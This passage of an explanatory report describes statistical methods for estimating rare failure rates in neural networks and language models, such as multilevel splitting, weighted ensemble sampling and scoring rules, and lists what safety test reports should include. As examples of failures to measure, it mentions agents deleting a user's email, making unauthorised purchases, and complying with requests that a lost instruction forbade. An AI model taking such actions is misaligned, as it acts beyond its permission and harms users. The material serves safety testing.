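2. Keep the 100 with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the first level, which 1 version in 10 reaches.
3. Copy these 100 until there are 1,000 again. Alter each copy slightly, in a way that follows the noise distribution, and undo any change that takes it below the level.
4. Repeat from the second step until the score is high enough for the recogniser to write "okay".

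The failure rate is the product of the rates at each stage:

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × P(level 3 | level 2) × …

If the recogniser fails after four stages, each with a probability of 1 in 10, the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Estimating it this way takes about 4,000 runs, or more if each copy needs several alterations. A tester who ran 4,000 random versions instead would have a 67% chance of seeing no failures. If the samples at each stage were independent, the typical error would be about 19%, and counting failures would take about 280,000 runs to be as precise. But the copies resemble one another, so the error is larger.

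Early work applied this kind of method to random damage. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) proposed measuring robustness as a probability over ordinary inputs, rather than in the worst case, and estimating it with importance sampling. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) used multilevel splitting instead, because importance sampling often works poorly for inputs with many dimensions. In its image example, every change up to a fixed size is equally likely, and the score compares the network's strongest wrong label with the right one. The method covers randomness in the input to a deterministic network.

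If the true failure rate is zero, splitting can go on forever without reaching a failure. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate falls below a preset minimum, and return zero. A tester should report such a result as "below the minimum".

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to twelve language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to their internal values. Random numbers determine the tokens in each prompt, and the score is the length or repetitiveness of the reply. Each model always output its most probable next token, so the estimates reflect only randomness in the input. Some estimates required as few as 200 runs. Length is a convenient score because it can rise gradually, but many safety failures have no comparable measure.

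Splitting can also work on the output. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use only the original model to generate many replies to the same prompt, and pause it several times as it writes. They sort the unfinished replies into groups, copy those in sparsely filled groups and drop some from crowded ones. They give each reply a weight and adjust the weights so that every group keeps its total probability.

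For one children's story prompt, the chance of a toxic continuation was about 1.2 in 100,000. Over 40 repetitions, the best versions of Liu and colleagues' method gave an average estimate within 5% of that rate, whereas Angell and colleagues' method averaged 35% too high. But individual estimates varied by more than the rate itself, and the most efficient version Liu and colleagues list for this prompt was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. When they sorted the replies into groups at random, 91% of runs gave an estimate of zero. Their method also had smaller errors than Angell and colleagues' on three kinds of harmful request, but those failures occurred in 0.25% to 3.8% of replies, often enough to count directly.

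### Checking an estimate of a rare event

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) provides a benchmark in which small models receive strings of random tokens, and the task is to estimate how often a chosen token will be the model's top prediction. The true rates come from running about 4.3 billion random inputs. The benchmark covers randomness in the input, for rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses it to test a splitting method that alters the model's internal values instead of its text.

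They also proposed a way to score such estimates. For a true rate *q* and an estimate *p*, the penalty is

penalty = ∫ from *q* to *p* of (*t* − *q*) × (*t* + ε)^(−α) d*t*

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, whereas some older measures give an infinite penalty. The setting α determines how heavily the measure penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. Leaving aside the small effect of ε, a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate receive the same penalty when α is 1.5. When α is 2, the penalty for the underestimate is almost five times as large. For any α, the penalty is zero only if the estimate is exactly right.

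The best-performing method depended on the choice of α. With α at 1.5, the new splitting method beat its strongest rival on two of the three models and tied on the third. With α at 2, the rival did better because it tended to overestimate. Older importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. A tester comparing methods should therefore decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate before seeing the results.

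This test is narrow because the models had only one to four layers and the inputs were random tokens rather than sentences. Even 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four examples of a 1-in-a-billion event, so the reference rate for such an event is uncertain by about half.

In ordinary safety testing, nobody knows the true rate. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check an estimate without it. The paper studies how often a tiny story-writing model produces text that is very hard to read. The method repeatedly rewrites the end of a story, favours changes that make it harder to read, and later corrects for that bias. It accounts for randomness in the output for a fixed prompt.

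Dorman and colleagues calculated a 96% interval from the variation between separate runs. They also compared each estimate with the one from the first half of its run. For some of the rarest outputs, the difference was about as large as the estimate, so they consider those estimates reliable only to within about a factor of ten. Any tester can run both checks. But neither can detect a failure that every run misses, and when Yang and colleagues tried this method on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, it found none.

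### Use with natural noise

None of these studies tested its method on recorded natural noise:

| Study | Chance covered | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Input, with output included | Requests and instructions written by AI |
| Angell and colleagues | Output | Fixed requests and AI rewrites |
| Yang and colleagues | Output | Fixed prompts |
| Liu and colleagues | Output | Story openings and harmful requests |
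| Dorman and colleagues | Output | Story openings |
| Webb and colleagues | Input | Clean inputs with random changes |
| Parulekar and Liu | Input | Random tokens |
| Eshra and colleagues | Input | Prompts made from random numbers |

Splitting on inputs needs a known noise distribution, because the tester has to alter the noise and know how likely the altered version is. This is possible with synthetic noise. For speech, the tester can draw the background clip, its starting point and its loudness from set distributions. The distribution behind a collection of real calls isn't known, but the tester can still draw calls at random, which is enough for the forecast of Jones and colleagues and for the methods that cover only the output.

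An estimate for synthetic noise applies only to the distribution the tester chose. Eshra and colleagues found that their probabilities varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, and warn against treating them as rates in real use.

Splitting also works best when failure becomes steadily more likely as the score rises. Noise strength is a poor score, as the billing calls with quiet television showed. A score from the model, such as the probability of "okay", is more promising.

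Some failures, such as an agent deleting a user's email, have no obvious score. Dorman and colleagues suggest finding a smoothly varying measure that correlates with the failure. Yang and colleagues point out that training a model to predict the failure has the same problem as counting it, because ordinary runs contain almost no examples.

Failures caused by a lost instruction may be too rare to count directly, but they happen in stages that a tester can measure separately. Suppose the summary omits a rule in 1 of 100 compacted sessions, the user later asks for something the rule forbids in 1 of 50 of those sessions, and the agent then complies in 1 of 10. Multiplying these rates gives 1 failure in 50,000 compacted sessions. A few thousand runs are enough to measure each stage, provided that they start from sessions that went through the previous stage. The agent may behave differently when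 the tester deletes the rule from the summary by hand than when compaction omits it.

Any method that searches for a known kind of failure can miss a new one. Liu and colleagues tested this by broadening their definition of toxic text after they had collected the samples. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was off by 3% under the original definition, but 58% too low under the broadest one, because the method's altered model rarely wrote the newly included kinds of text. The best versions of Liu and colleagues' method stayed within about 2%. But their broader definition only lowered the threshold on the same toxicity score, so it wouldn't reveal a completely different failure, such as an unauthorised purchase.

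A tester should therefore save all outputs and spend part of the budget on ordinary runs with noisy inputs from real use. If 100,000 such runs produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000 for every kind of failure the grader can recognise, including kinds nobody thought to search for.

For an open model, a tester could also combine two of the methods. They would sample 1,000 noisy messages at random from real use, estimate each message's elicitation probability from 500 replies by an altered model, and extrapolate from the ten highest. This takes 500,000 replies but covers only 1,000 inputs. A kind of noise that affects 1 in 1,000 noisy messages would be missing from 37% of such samples. If the ten highest values all came from café noise, the forecast would apply only to café noise. Separate forecasts for each stratum would help with kinds of noise the tester already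 knows about.

### What to report

A rate below the reach of counting is hard to interpret without the following details:

- The noise distribution: where the inputs came from, when, which kinds of noise they contained and in what proportions. If the noise was synthetic, the report should give the settings and explain how they compare with real use.
- The interval: an upper limit as well as a best estimate, with the unit and the number of independent sessions. The conditional rate and the overall rate need separate figures.
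- The assumptions: whether the method covers chance in the input, the output or both, what score it used, how far it extrapolated, and how often the grader missed failures or raised false alarms on noisy inputs.
- A check after release: a forecast that the developer writes down beforehand, with the amount of traffic it will examine and the result that would count against the forecast.

For example, a developer might forecast 1 unauthorised action per million noisy messages and plan to check 5 million randomly chosen noisy messages in the first month. The developer would expect 5 failures, and should count only those that people have confirmed. If the forecast is right, the chance of finding 10 or more is only about 3%, so that result would suggest that the true rate is higher. The chance of finding none is even lower, at 0.7%. If that happened, the developer could plant known failures to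 check whether the grader is missing failures or the model is safer than forecast.
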